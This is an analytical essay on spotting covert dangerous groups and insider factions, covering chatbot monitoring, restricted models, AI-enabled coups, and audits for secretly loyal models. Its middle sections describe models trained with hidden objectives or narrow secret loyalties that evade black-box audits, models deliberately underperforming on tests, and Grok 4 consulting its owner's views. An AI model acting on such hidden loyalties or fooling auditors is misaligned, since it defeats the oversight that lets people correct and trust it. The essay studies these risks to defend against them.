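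The number of referrals doesn't show whether OpenAI chose the right users to report. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison, and it didn't break the referrals down by outcome or place. An outsider would want to know how often the police found a real threat, and how many later attackers had accounts that the company had flagged but not reported. OpenAI plans to publish a first safety report in early 2027, with "relevant data" that may or may not include these numbers.

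A company can also act without calling the police. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent chats showed warning signs. It could also end conversations in which someone was fixating on violence, and repeated cases could lead to a temporary pause of the account. These measures are less harsh on an innocent user than a police visit. They achieve little by themselves against a determined group, because its members can go elsewhere and the restrictions give them a reason to do so.

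Another proposal would take part of the decision away from the company. Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic. Outside experts would have no corporate image to protect, but more strangers would read private conversations, most of them innocent.

### What monitoring cannot see

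None of these methods work on a downloaded model, because its developer never receives the requests. A company's records may still show when a suspicious customer stopped using its service, but not whether the customer switched to a downloaded model or lost interest.

When someone resells access to an AI service, the AI company's records point to the reseller instead of the buyer. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes criminals who trade prompts, tools and access to AI instead of building their own models. If one reseller serves 200 buyers, the company may have only one name and a mix of unrelated requests. Banning the reseller cuts off all 200 buyers but doesn't reveal which of them, if any, belonged to a dangerous group.

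A project is also difficult to recognise from small pieces of it. Requests for help translating an email to a supplier, repairing a pump and drawing up a rota could all come from an ordinary small business. Investigators who have already linked the accounts can put the pieces together, but not if the members use different companies that don't share information.

Companies can share information much more easily when they have something definite to share, as they do in child protection. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* calls for coordination across many organisations, and companies have long exchanged digital fingerprints of known illegal images. A match reveals almost nothing about innocent users. A request about a pump has no such fingerprint, so companies could find the pattern only by pooling the ordinary conversations of very large numbers of people.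 Sharing details of accounts that an investigator has already found good reason to ban would be far less intrusive.

Splitting up work also creates problems for the group. An agent can't run a whole project without a description of it, and one that gets only fragments can't plan ahead or detect that two parts don't fit together. Secretive leaders have the same problem with human members who don't know the plan. A group that hides its purpose from the AI company may therefore lose much of what made agents attractive and have to do more of the planning itself.

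### Identity checks and restricted models

Most people can open a chatbot account without proving who they are. OpenAI already uses an outside firm, Persona, to check users who say its system has wrongly classed them as under 18, so wider checks would be technically possible. Wider checks would make it harder for a banned user to return, and might well have caught the second Tumbler Ridge account. They would also help investigators link accounts and give the police a name.

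Determined people can defeat identity checks. Fraud rings have fooled banks with forged photographs of customers holding identity documents, according to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), and banks have had much longer than AI companies to improve their methods. A new covert group may not need forgeries, because nobody is looking for its members yet and they can give their real names. The unwitting researchers at the Social Research Center could presumably have passed any identity check honestly. The checks would also require hundreds of millions of people to hand over documents, and some, including dissidents with good reason to hide, would stop using the service.

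Checking every user therefore has major drawbacks and only a modest benefit. It also doesn't settle what a company must do when it notices something alarming, a gap that CIPPIC sees in proposals to restrict access to chatbots. OpenAI knew enough about the Tumbler Ridge attacker to ban the account, but made a mistake in how it handled the case after the ban.

The case is better for restricting only the models that are most capable at hacking or biology. A company could offer these to approved hospitals, laboratories and security firms, and give everyone else a version that refuses the most dangerous requests. With a few thousand customers instead of hundreds of millions, it could confirm that each organisation exists, ask what the work is for and keep a log for every named user. Odd requests would also be easier to spot, because the company would know what a vaccine laboratory normally asks.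 The rule would most hurt small laboratories and independent researchers, who find it hardest to prove that they are genuine.

For hacking, the protection would probably last only about half a year, until open-weight models caught up. This delay would still help if security firms used it to find and fix weaknesses first. In biology the delay may help more, because a group also needs time to equip a laboratory and learn to work in it.

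Restrictions can also fail if reviewers approve the wrong people. Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through front companies. A front that employed real scientists might satisfy a reviewer who only checked documents, though an unannounced visit would be harder to pass. A member who already works at a genuine laboratory would not need a front. The researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax attacks would surely have qualified for access.

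## Checking for a faction inside an AI company or government

Restricting a dangerous model to approved customers doesn't prevent misuse by the people who made it. AI companies often use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and some of their staff can use versions with few safeguards. A covert group among those staff would leave few of the traces that expose outsiders.

*AI Integrity* (2026) compares the people who might tamper with an AI model. Terrorists have moderate technical ability and tight budgets, and can reach the model only indirectly, through public data. Insiders can work directly on the systems that train it, and might act out of ideology or a personal grievance, or because a foreign government recruited them. Each insider is limited mainly by their own access and expertise.

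A junior engineer has to hide a project from colleagues, but a chief executive or minister may be able to order those colleagues to help or move them to other work.

### Why seizing power takes so many people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the main case for worrying about senior insiders. The paper, published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

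But a minority can carry out a coup if the majority thinks the outcome is already settled. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers don't want to fight their own army, so most will side with whoever they expect to win. Keeping power is harder. After one coup in Ghana, widespread discontent led the country to return to a more democratic government.

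An elected leader can also remove the limits on their power one at a time, for example by filling the courts with supporters. Davidson calls the result an executive coup and gives Venezuela as the best example. Such a leader needs many helpers and has to offer them a justification they can believe.

### How AI could replace their cooperation

Forethought describes three ways AI could make these helpers unnecessary. First, leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. This need not look sinister at first. For example, a government might buy military robots in a hurry and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when they conflict.

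Secondly, a model could have a secret loyalty. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to arrange this. If AI systems already did most of the research there, the executive could use them to make the company's next model secretly loyal. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army might eventually buy one of them.

A few people could have exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy, and could use it against their opponents. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties harder to find, because the auditors would have weaker AI than the people they were checking.

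These scenarios all involve AI that surpasses the best human experts, and the most dramatic ones also require robots that can fully replace soldiers. But the secret-loyalty argument depends on the automation of AI research, which is already under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. A faction in an AI company may therefore be able to do without colleagues some time before a faction in an army can do without soldiers. Needing fewer colleagues would also reduce the number of people who could leak the plan.

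### Objections to the coup argument

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, found it hard to believe that a third of an army could beat the other two-thirds. Davidson agreed that it couldn't if the majority knew they were all on the same side, but his argument depends on their not knowing. Filan also suggested that a coup would be difficult if AI systems' loyalties varied as much as people's. Davidson replied that 10% of the systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

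That proviso matters because a government can decide in advance how its military AI should respond to an illegal seizure of power. Human soldiers, by contrast, may hesitate because they don't know what their comrades will do. If the 90% would actively protect the lawful government, the 10% loyal to the plotters would face a majority that Davidson admits it couldn't beat. Designing such a response is difficult, though, because both sides in a real crisis may claim to be acting legally.

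Armies also test the AI systems they buy. Forethought argues that the company's internal systems may already have the secret loyalty, and could put great effort into passing the army's tests. This is possible in principle, but each generation of systems would have to pass the loyalty on intact while the company's staff and outside auditors were looking for it. Forethought accepts that detection methods will improve too, and that it would currently be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

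A more practical worry is that leaders who want power can remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some safeguards can't be removed without other people's consent. For example, a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company by itself. Many would-be usurpers may also be opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling controls first. And if an executive suddenly orders the security team to stop keeping logs, the team has something definite to report.

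The hardest trade-off is over who should have the most capable models. Keeping them from the public makes it harder for sects and terrorists to misuse them, but it leaves a few insiders with abilities that nobody else has. Forethought recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of different political parties, and having several of them monitor how everyone uses the models. This seems the best compromise, although each organisation given access is another place someone could steal a model from.

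### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses "principal" to mean the person or organisation that a loyal model serves. A secret loyalty has to be both deliberate and undisclosed, which rules out a model that openly favours its maker's products or one that develops a strange goal by accident.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, classifies secret loyalties by when they activate and what the model then does. The examples below are illustrations.

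| | Takes one fixed action | Chooses its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Activates only on a narrow signal | Gives a prepared answer when a certain phrase appears | Works for its principal in whatever way seems best, but only after the signal |
| Looks for opportunities all the time | Recommends its principal's company whenever a purchase comes up | Behaves like a human spy in every task |

A group planning a coup would benefit most from an AI model with the broadest kind of secret loyalty, because nobody can foresee every situation in which the model might help. This kind of loyalty would also give auditors the most chances to notice something. Researchers have so far built only narrow loyalties, and it is unclear whether current methods can produce broader ones.

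A public case from July 2025 shows what such behaviour might look like, although it may have been an accident. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from information the model had about who made it. Outsiders who see only the behaviour can't easily tell whether somebody planned it.

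Auditors looking for a loyalty in a model, rather than an unknown fault, can narrow their search because a loyalty has to favour somebody, and only a limited number of people and governments have both the means and the motive to arrange one. Auditors can list them, test the model in situations where their interests are at stake, and compare its behaviour when someone similar takes their place. If the model helps cover up one minister's corruption but refuses to do the same for five others, they have reason to investigate who trained it.

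### How well audits find hidden behaviour

Researchers test audits by building models with hidden objectives and asking other people to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever its automated graders would reward, including things the graders rewarded by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. Four teams are a very small sample, but the result suggests that auditors are at a serious disadvantage if they can only chat with a model.

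Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They built 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 investigations per set.

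The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to generate varied test prompts, raised this to 58%. That tool succeeded in 86.6% of investigations on the models easiest to audit, but gave almost no improvement over conversation on the hardest. An investigator who doesn't know how someone tampered with a model therefore can't assume the 58% figure applies.

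Tools that read a model's internal calculations helped less than the 2025 result might suggest. Five such tools raised success on one group of models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but they often lowered it on harder models. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool sometimes turned up useful evidence that the agent didn't use well. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better. It also had no access to the training data, while three of the four teams in the earlier experiment did.

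*AuditBench* can't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a model with no hidden behavior, because every model in it had one. In practice, a company with 50 internal models probably has no secretly loyal ones, but an agent that must make ten guesses about each model will still produce 500 suspicions.

Narrow loyalties are especially hard to find from outside. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models of three sizes, built to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician only when the user already held certain extreme views. The models did this about 70% of the time with such users and very rarely otherwise. Auditors using five standard questioning methods found the loyalty only when they knew which politician it served, and even then no method succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

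A model's secret loyalty to someone is hard to detect largely because the model rarely has occasion to act on it. Suppose the right conditions arise in one conversation in 100,000, and the model then acts on its loyalty 70% of the time. An auditor who runs 10,000 random test conversations has only about a 7% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. An auditor who knows whom the model is loyal to can concentrate on conversations about that person.

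Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for anything worrying. That model could pick out the harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than when they were common. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that comparing a model's internal activity before and after extra training on a narrow subject can reveal what the subject was. Auditors need a trustworthy copy of the earlier model to make this comparison, so a company should save one at each stage of training and keep it where the training team can't alter it.

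These methods have limits too. Kwon and colleagues warn that harmful training data can look innocent when read, and that a very narrow loyalty may leave a fainter internal trace. Still, the experiments show that if a company only lets auditors chat with a model, a clean result is weak evidence that the model has no secret loyalties.

### Logs and approvals

A faction whose members can use a model without safeguards can do a great deal even if the model has no secret loyalty. Auditing the model won't reveal this misuse, but usage logs might. Forethought recommends that companies record how their staff use AI and review the records alongside information about each person's job. A security engineer who asks a model to find flaws in the company's software is probably doing their job, but the same requests from the chief executive's private office would need an explanation.

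Logs could reveal a faction only if they recorded who made each request, what the model did and how much compute it used. Reviewers would have to look at several weeks of requests together, because a single request may resemble lawful lobbying or routine security work. They would also need a copy of the logs that the people under review can't edit. If the security team reports to an executive who belongs to the faction, the board or an outside auditor should hold that copy.

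Requiring several people to approve sensitive work makes secrecy harder. Suppose a faction has ten members in a company of 1,000 people. If one randomly chosen employee has to approve each change to a model, the chance that the reviewer belongs to the faction is 1 in 100. With two random reviewers, the chance that both belong to it is about 1 in 11,000. This protection disappears if the faction's leader chooses the reviewers, and it weakens if reviewers approve whatever a senior colleague sends them. Forethought therefore suggests dividing the stages of development among different teams, and keeping people in charge of each stage even after AI could do all the work.

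A digital fingerprint can reveal tampering after training. The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from all of a model's weights, and changing even one weight almost certainly produces a different code. If the company stores the code in several safe places, anyone with access to the weights can check later whether the model is still the same. The fingerprint won't reveal changes the faction made before the company calculated the code.

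Forethought recommends that no single official should control enough military AI for a coup, and that the armed forces should use several independent suppliers. If one supplier's models had a secret loyalty, the other suppliers' models could still resist. Kwon and colleagues add that governments should get their testing tools from a different source than the models they test, because a faction that had corrupted a model might also have corrupted a test from the same source.

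### Models that outsiders don't know about

Outside testers have traditionally examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses the model internally. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, is mainly worried about AI that escapes human control. The argument applies at least as well to a human faction, which might never release its best model.

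If nobody has to disclose internal models, outsiders may not know that one exists, and a small group can get much further ahead than its rivals or its government realise. A model that is secretly loyal to someone could also deliberately do badly on tests, so that its abilities look ordinary to everyone else. Forethought wants companies to disclose what their internal models can do, who uses them, what for and with how much compute. It suggests giving the full details to several trusted bodies and publishing a redacted version.

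Compute may be the most useful of these, because a faction can describe a project misleadingly but still needs chips to run it. But the records of compute use would have to be precise. If a company has chips equal to one million H100s and can't account for 2% of them, the missing share equals 20,000 H100s, which the Canary Institute estimates is enough to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. An auditor would therefore need to compare the machines' scheduling records with what each team says it is working on.

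### Evaluators inside the company

In a September plan, Dario Amodei asked AI companies to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The others are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier.

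Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine.

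Evaluators who talk to staff every day have much better access than outside testers have usually had, and they may hear about things that no document would reveal. But to find a faction, they would need access to more than models and safety teams. They would have to see executives' use of unrestricted models, the compute accounts, and any project the company hides from most of its employees. They would also need a way to report a suspicion to someone other than the people they suspect. A power to redact is reasonable when it protects trade secrets, but it becomes a serious weakness if the person using it belongs to the faction.

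Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That money could train many evaluators, but it could also make them dependent on the industry they examine.

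The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more generally to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race that Amodei wants to slow down. He also reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chillier reception outside Anthropic for the November proposals.

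Karpf's objection applies more strongly to factions than to most other risks. A company has good commercial reasons to find out whether its model is unreliable, but its leaders have no such reason to investigate themselves. Government-appointed evaluators would solve that problem in an AI company, but not in a centralised state project whose leaders belong to the same government. Forethought wants the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries to oversee any such project.

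### What the law requires companies to disclose

Existing laws focus on accidents and on misuse by customers. They may still produce records that help to expose a faction.

| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Duties most relevant to a faction | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, send the state summaries of risks from internal models | A secret change to a model that has not yet hurt anyone |
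| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Tampering that the company hasn't noticed or doesn't treat as an incident |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Assess serious risks, report incidents, protect the most capable models | Purely internal models, and military or national security uses |
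| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, audits, oversight by the board | Anything the company chooses not to examine |

SB 53 comes closest to covering secret internal development. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models and to send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. The definition doesn't include a bloodless seizure of power. Developers must report unauthorised changes to a model's weights only if the changes lead to death or injury, so a company that discovered a secret loyalty in its model might have no clear duty under that rule to tell anyone.

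California is still working out how to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) expects the state's choices to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Asking companies to cover secret loyalties in their summaries would be a small addition, but unless an outsider checked the answer, it would rely on each company to report honestly on any faction within it.

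The EU AI Act covers a wide range of risks but applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only internally may fall outside it. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where a faction in a government would be most dangerous.

The US federal government still relies mainly on voluntary promises from AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". A board that asks the right questions could expose a faction among the engineers, but it is less likely to expose one led by the chief executive, who may have chosen some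 of the board's members and controls most of what they read.

Amodei has asked for compulsory rules since at least June. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Tests for secret loyalties would be a separate requirement, and the audit experiments suggest that a law should guarantee testers access to training data. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is more relevant to factions because it proposes that developers protect their whole development environment against threats from inside as well as outside the company.

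### Protecting people who report a faction

All of these checks can miss something a colleague notices, such as an unexplained project or a training run that nobody will discuss. SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done. The company must share each report with its directors and senior officers, except any accused in the report.

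Someone reporting a faction would need that exception. The special protection's main weakness is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, but an engineer on another team might be the first to see an odd change to the training data. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected breaches of the law, but, as Forethought points out, putting a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal in itself.

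Protection elsewhere is uneven. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, which would protect AI workers nationwide who report dangers to the public. Most federal employees can already go to an inspector general, and those in intelligence agencies have a legal route to the congressional intelligence committees. The route to Congress matters if the faction includes the president, who might try to dismiss an inspector general but can't dismiss a member of Congress.

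A law against retaliation won't help much if nobody acts on an employee's report, as happened for years with Frederic Whitehurst's letters to his superiors at the FBI. A regulator that receives a report about a secret loyalty needs staff who understand how companies train models, and the legal power to secure the logs, weights and training data before anyone can delete them. An employee can help by giving the regulator specific details to check, such as the date of a training run or the name of the account that started it.

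## Combining weak signs and deciding when to act

Investigators rarely get a tip as specific as a colleague's report naming a training run and the account that started it. More often they have a server order that doesn't fit the buyer, a flagged chatbot account, or a report from a worried brother. Each usually has an innocent explanation, so investigators have to judge how strong the signs are together and what response they justify.

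### Why most alarms are false

Suppose investigators check 1,000,000 groups, 10 of which are dangerous. Their test catches 99% of the dangerous groups and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, which is better than most real tests. It would still flag about 1,000 innocent groups and about 10 dangerous ones, so only about 1% of the flagged groups would be dangerous.

People often get this wrong because they confuse the chance that an innocent group sets off the alarm, which is 0.1%, with the chance that a group that set off the alarm is innocent, which is 99%. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) uses almost the same numbers for a search for alien radio signals. An astronomer who made this mistake would be 99.9% sure of having found aliens.

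Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives a formula for how strong a sign has to be. Its strength is the likelihood ratio (LR), which is the share of dangerous groups that show the sign divided by the share of innocent groups that show it. If the base rate is π and an alarm should be right with probability α, the sign needs:

LR ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a test needs a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 for half of its alarms to be correct. The test in the example has a ratio of 990. Pollanen writes about the tools American courts use to predict which defendants will be violent if released before trial. The base rate there is around 3%, some 3,000 times higher than in the example, but a tool still needs a ratio of 32 to meet the same standard. Existing tools have ratios of about 2 to 6.

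Computer security has had the same problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson pointed it out in 2000 in programs that detect network intruders. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still raised a false alarm in about 1 in 100 harmless cases, and very few had reached 1 in 1,000.

### Adding a second and a third sign

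Investigators can look for other signs before they act on an alarm. Suppose the second sign is a hardware purchase that doesn't fit the buyer, and the third is a warning from someone who knows the members. Suppose also that each appears in 90% of dangerous groups and 1% of innocent ones, and, for now, that the signs are independent, meaning that an innocent group with one of them is no more likely than other innocent groups to have another.

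| Signs required | Dangerous groups flagged | Innocent groups flagged | Alarms that are right | Dangerous groups missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| First and second | 8.9 | 10 | 47% | 11% |
| All three | 8.0 | 0.1 | 99% | 20% |

Three signs that prove little separately can therefore make a strong case together. But investigators who insist on all three will miss about two of the ten dangerous groups. They could instead require the first sign and at least one of the other two. This would flag about 30 groups, a third of them dangerous, and miss only 2% of the dangerous ones. If they have the staff to look closely at 30 groups, this is probably the better rule.

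Real signs are seldom independent. A small biosecurity company might ask a chatbot about pathogens, buy its own servers to keep its work confidential, and be secretive enough to worry a neighbour. Suppose that 20% of the innocent groups with the first sign also have the second, and that half of those have the third. About 100 innocent groups would then have all three signs, along with the eight dangerous ones. Only 7% of the flagged groups would be dangerous, compared with 99% if the signs were independent.

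Signs can also look independent when they aren't. Reports from a bank, a neighbour and the local police might all repeat one rumour, so an investigator should find out who first noticed each sign and how.

Official attention can itself produce warning signs. Pollanen illustrates this with a calculation from assumed figures, using ten recorded risk factors such as earlier arrests. Each factor appears for 15% of the harmless people in a lightly policed community and 35% of those in a heavily policed one. Although both communities have the same rate of violence, 64% of the "high risk" flags are right in the first and only 11% in the second. Similarly, an unpopular sect that attracts many complaints and official visits will have a thick file, but the thickness is poor evidence that the sect is dangerous.

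### The dispute over data mining

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials considered searching large collections of personal records for signs of terrorist planning. IBM engineer Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this wouldn't work. They objected to searching everyone's data for a pattern that might indicate terrorism, but not to following a known suspect's links to other people.

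Their first reason was that there is no such pattern to learn. Card companies can study many thousands of frauds every year, but major terrorist attacks are rare and each is planned differently. Their second reason was false alarms. Retailers use similar methods to decide who gets advertisements, and typically more than 90% of those people don't buy anything. A wasted advertisement costs about a dollar, but a wrong guess about terrorism could put an innocent person under surveillance.

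Jonas and Harper thought the government could have disrupted the September 11 plot by following the leads it already had. The CIA learned in March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had links to al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't tell the FBI. His name and address were in the San Diego phone book. In August 2001 the FBI began looking for al-Hazmi's associate Khalid al-Mihdhar, but it assigned only one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and gave him 30 days to open a case. The hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card, so finding one or two of them might have led investigators to the rest.

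The same paper describes an experiment by Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint. Soon after the attacks, he searched for people with characteristics he thought might suggest terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion. His final list of 1,200 people included five of the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper point out that over 99% of the names were wrong, even though Asher already knew what kind of people the attackers were.

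About one name in 240 on the list was a hijacker, compared with roughly one person in 16 million in the country as a whole. But hindsight may explain most of that difference. The list also missed 14 hijackers and made suspects of 1,195 other people, partly because of their religion.

The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reached a similar but less sweeping conclusion. Its expert committee judged that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor desirable, and that nobody should make an arrest or carry out a search because of a data-mining result alone. But it thought searching for known patterns could help decide where to send investigators. Terrorists may have few ways to attack a particular target, so analysts can look for the preparations those ways require. If this forces terrorists to try new methods,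 those are more likely to fail.

Others defended wider searches. Taipale (2007) told a Senate committee that counterterrorism needed predictive tools, and that good design could reconcile them with privacy. In Britain, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) examined powers to collect data on very large numbers of people, and found a "proven operational case" for the three already in use. Other methods could sometimes have achieved the same results, but were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. The government hadn't asked the reviewer whether the powers were desirable. His finding conflicts with Jonas and Harper less than it seems to, because bulk records can help investigators trace the contacts of someone they already suspect.

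Machine learning has improved a great deal since 2006, but there are still few known terrorists to train it on. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes Skynet, an NSA programme that analysed phone records. The agency trained it on six known terrorists, then tested whether it could find a seventh among 100,000 ordinary phone users. A single success or failure is almost no evidence of how well the method would find other terrorists.

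Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, explain why more data about each person may not help. A program that considers more details needs more examples of terrorists to learn which details matter. With too few, it will find meaningless coincidences, such as a link between terrorism and shoe size. Verhelst and colleagues expect machine learning to be better at predicting where and when ordinary crimes will happen than at predicting who will carry out a terrorist attack. Studies cited in *Risk Matrix for Violent Radicalization* reached about 80% accuracy using a database of known radicals. A test that wrongly flagged 20% of innocent groups would produce about 200,000 false alarms in the example above.

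The sceptics are right about searching a whole population for a general terrorist pattern, but their arithmetic is less discouraging when investigators have a good reason to search a smaller one. Suppose that five of the ten dangerous groups are among 10,000 organisations with access to some dangerous material or unreleased model. The test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would then flag those five and about ten innocent organisations, so a third of its alarms would be correct. Investigators would have to find the other five groups some other way.

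### What AI analysts change

An AI model can now read everything in a flagged case and write an assessment of it. This partly answers Jonas and Harper's first objection, because a language model can recognise a description of a planned attack without training on thousands of earlier plots. It also helps with the National Research Council's complaint that most data on terrorists are free text, audio and video, which older programs handled badly. Reviewing the 1,000 false alarms in the example would take one person about a year at two hours each, while a team of AI agents could make a first pass in a day or so.

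The base rate hasn't changed, and published tests suggest that AI reviewers still make too many mistakes to work alone. The closest evidence comes from models that screen text for harmful content. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a model that caught 78.6% of harmful requests in its developers' test, at a threshold that also flagged 5% of safe ones. The next best model caught 66.1%. The first model's result gives a likelihood ratio of about 16, which is useful for deciding what a person should read first, but a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 50,000 innocent groups in the example.

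*SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial text-safety service, found that the service flagged only 1.3% of harmless English texts chosen to be difficult. But if 1% of all texts were harmful, only 18% to 36% of its flags would be right in three of the six categories tested. The service raised no false alarms in the other three, but each had only about 115 harmless texts, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.2%. Testers would need about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1%.

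A second AI's opinion isn't independent evidence if both AIs have read the same records, and two models with similar training may well make the same mistake. An AI analyst is more useful when it looks for new evidence, such as whether a company that claims to sell software has any customers. Investigators should also ask it for the best innocent explanation and which fact would most easily settle the matter.

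### A ladder of responses

The response should be milder and easier to reverse when the evidence is weaker. The percentages in this table are rough judgements, not legal rules.

| Response | Chance that the group is dangerous | Who can authorise it | Cost if the group is innocent | Risk if the group is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | About 1% | The company or agency that holds the records | Some loss of privacy | It gains time |
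| Ask questions | A few per cent | Company staff or police | Worry and embarrassment | It learns that someone is suspicious |
| Inspect | 10% or more | A regulator with legal powers, or the owner by consent | Disruption, exposure of business secrets | It hides or destroys evidence |
| Cut off access | About 50% | An AI company, cloud provider or chip seller | Lost work and income | It goes elsewhere, out of sight |
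| Seek a warrant | Specific facts that satisfy a judge | A judge, at the request of police | A search of homes and private messages | It finds out and acts early |
| Intervene | 75% or more, unless an attack is imminent | Police and prosecutors, then a court | Loss of liberty, a ruined reputation | A weak case fails and the members go free |

In the example, about 1,000 groups show only the first sign, which would justify no more than a further check of records. Each of the 19 groups with two signs has a nearly even chance of being dangerous, so it would be reasonable to question or inspect them. For the eight with all three signs, investigators should go to a judge.

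American law sets no fixed percentage for most of these steps, but it requires specific facts. Jonas and Harper cite *Terry v. Ohio*, in which a police officer saw men pass a shop window again and again, apparently planning a robbery. The Supreme Court allowed him to question them briefly and check them for weapons, because their behaviour fitted a robbery but no common innocent activity. Much of what a covert group does online would fail that test because it also fits common innocent behaviour. For the later stages, Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges put "clear and convincing" evidence at about 75% on average.

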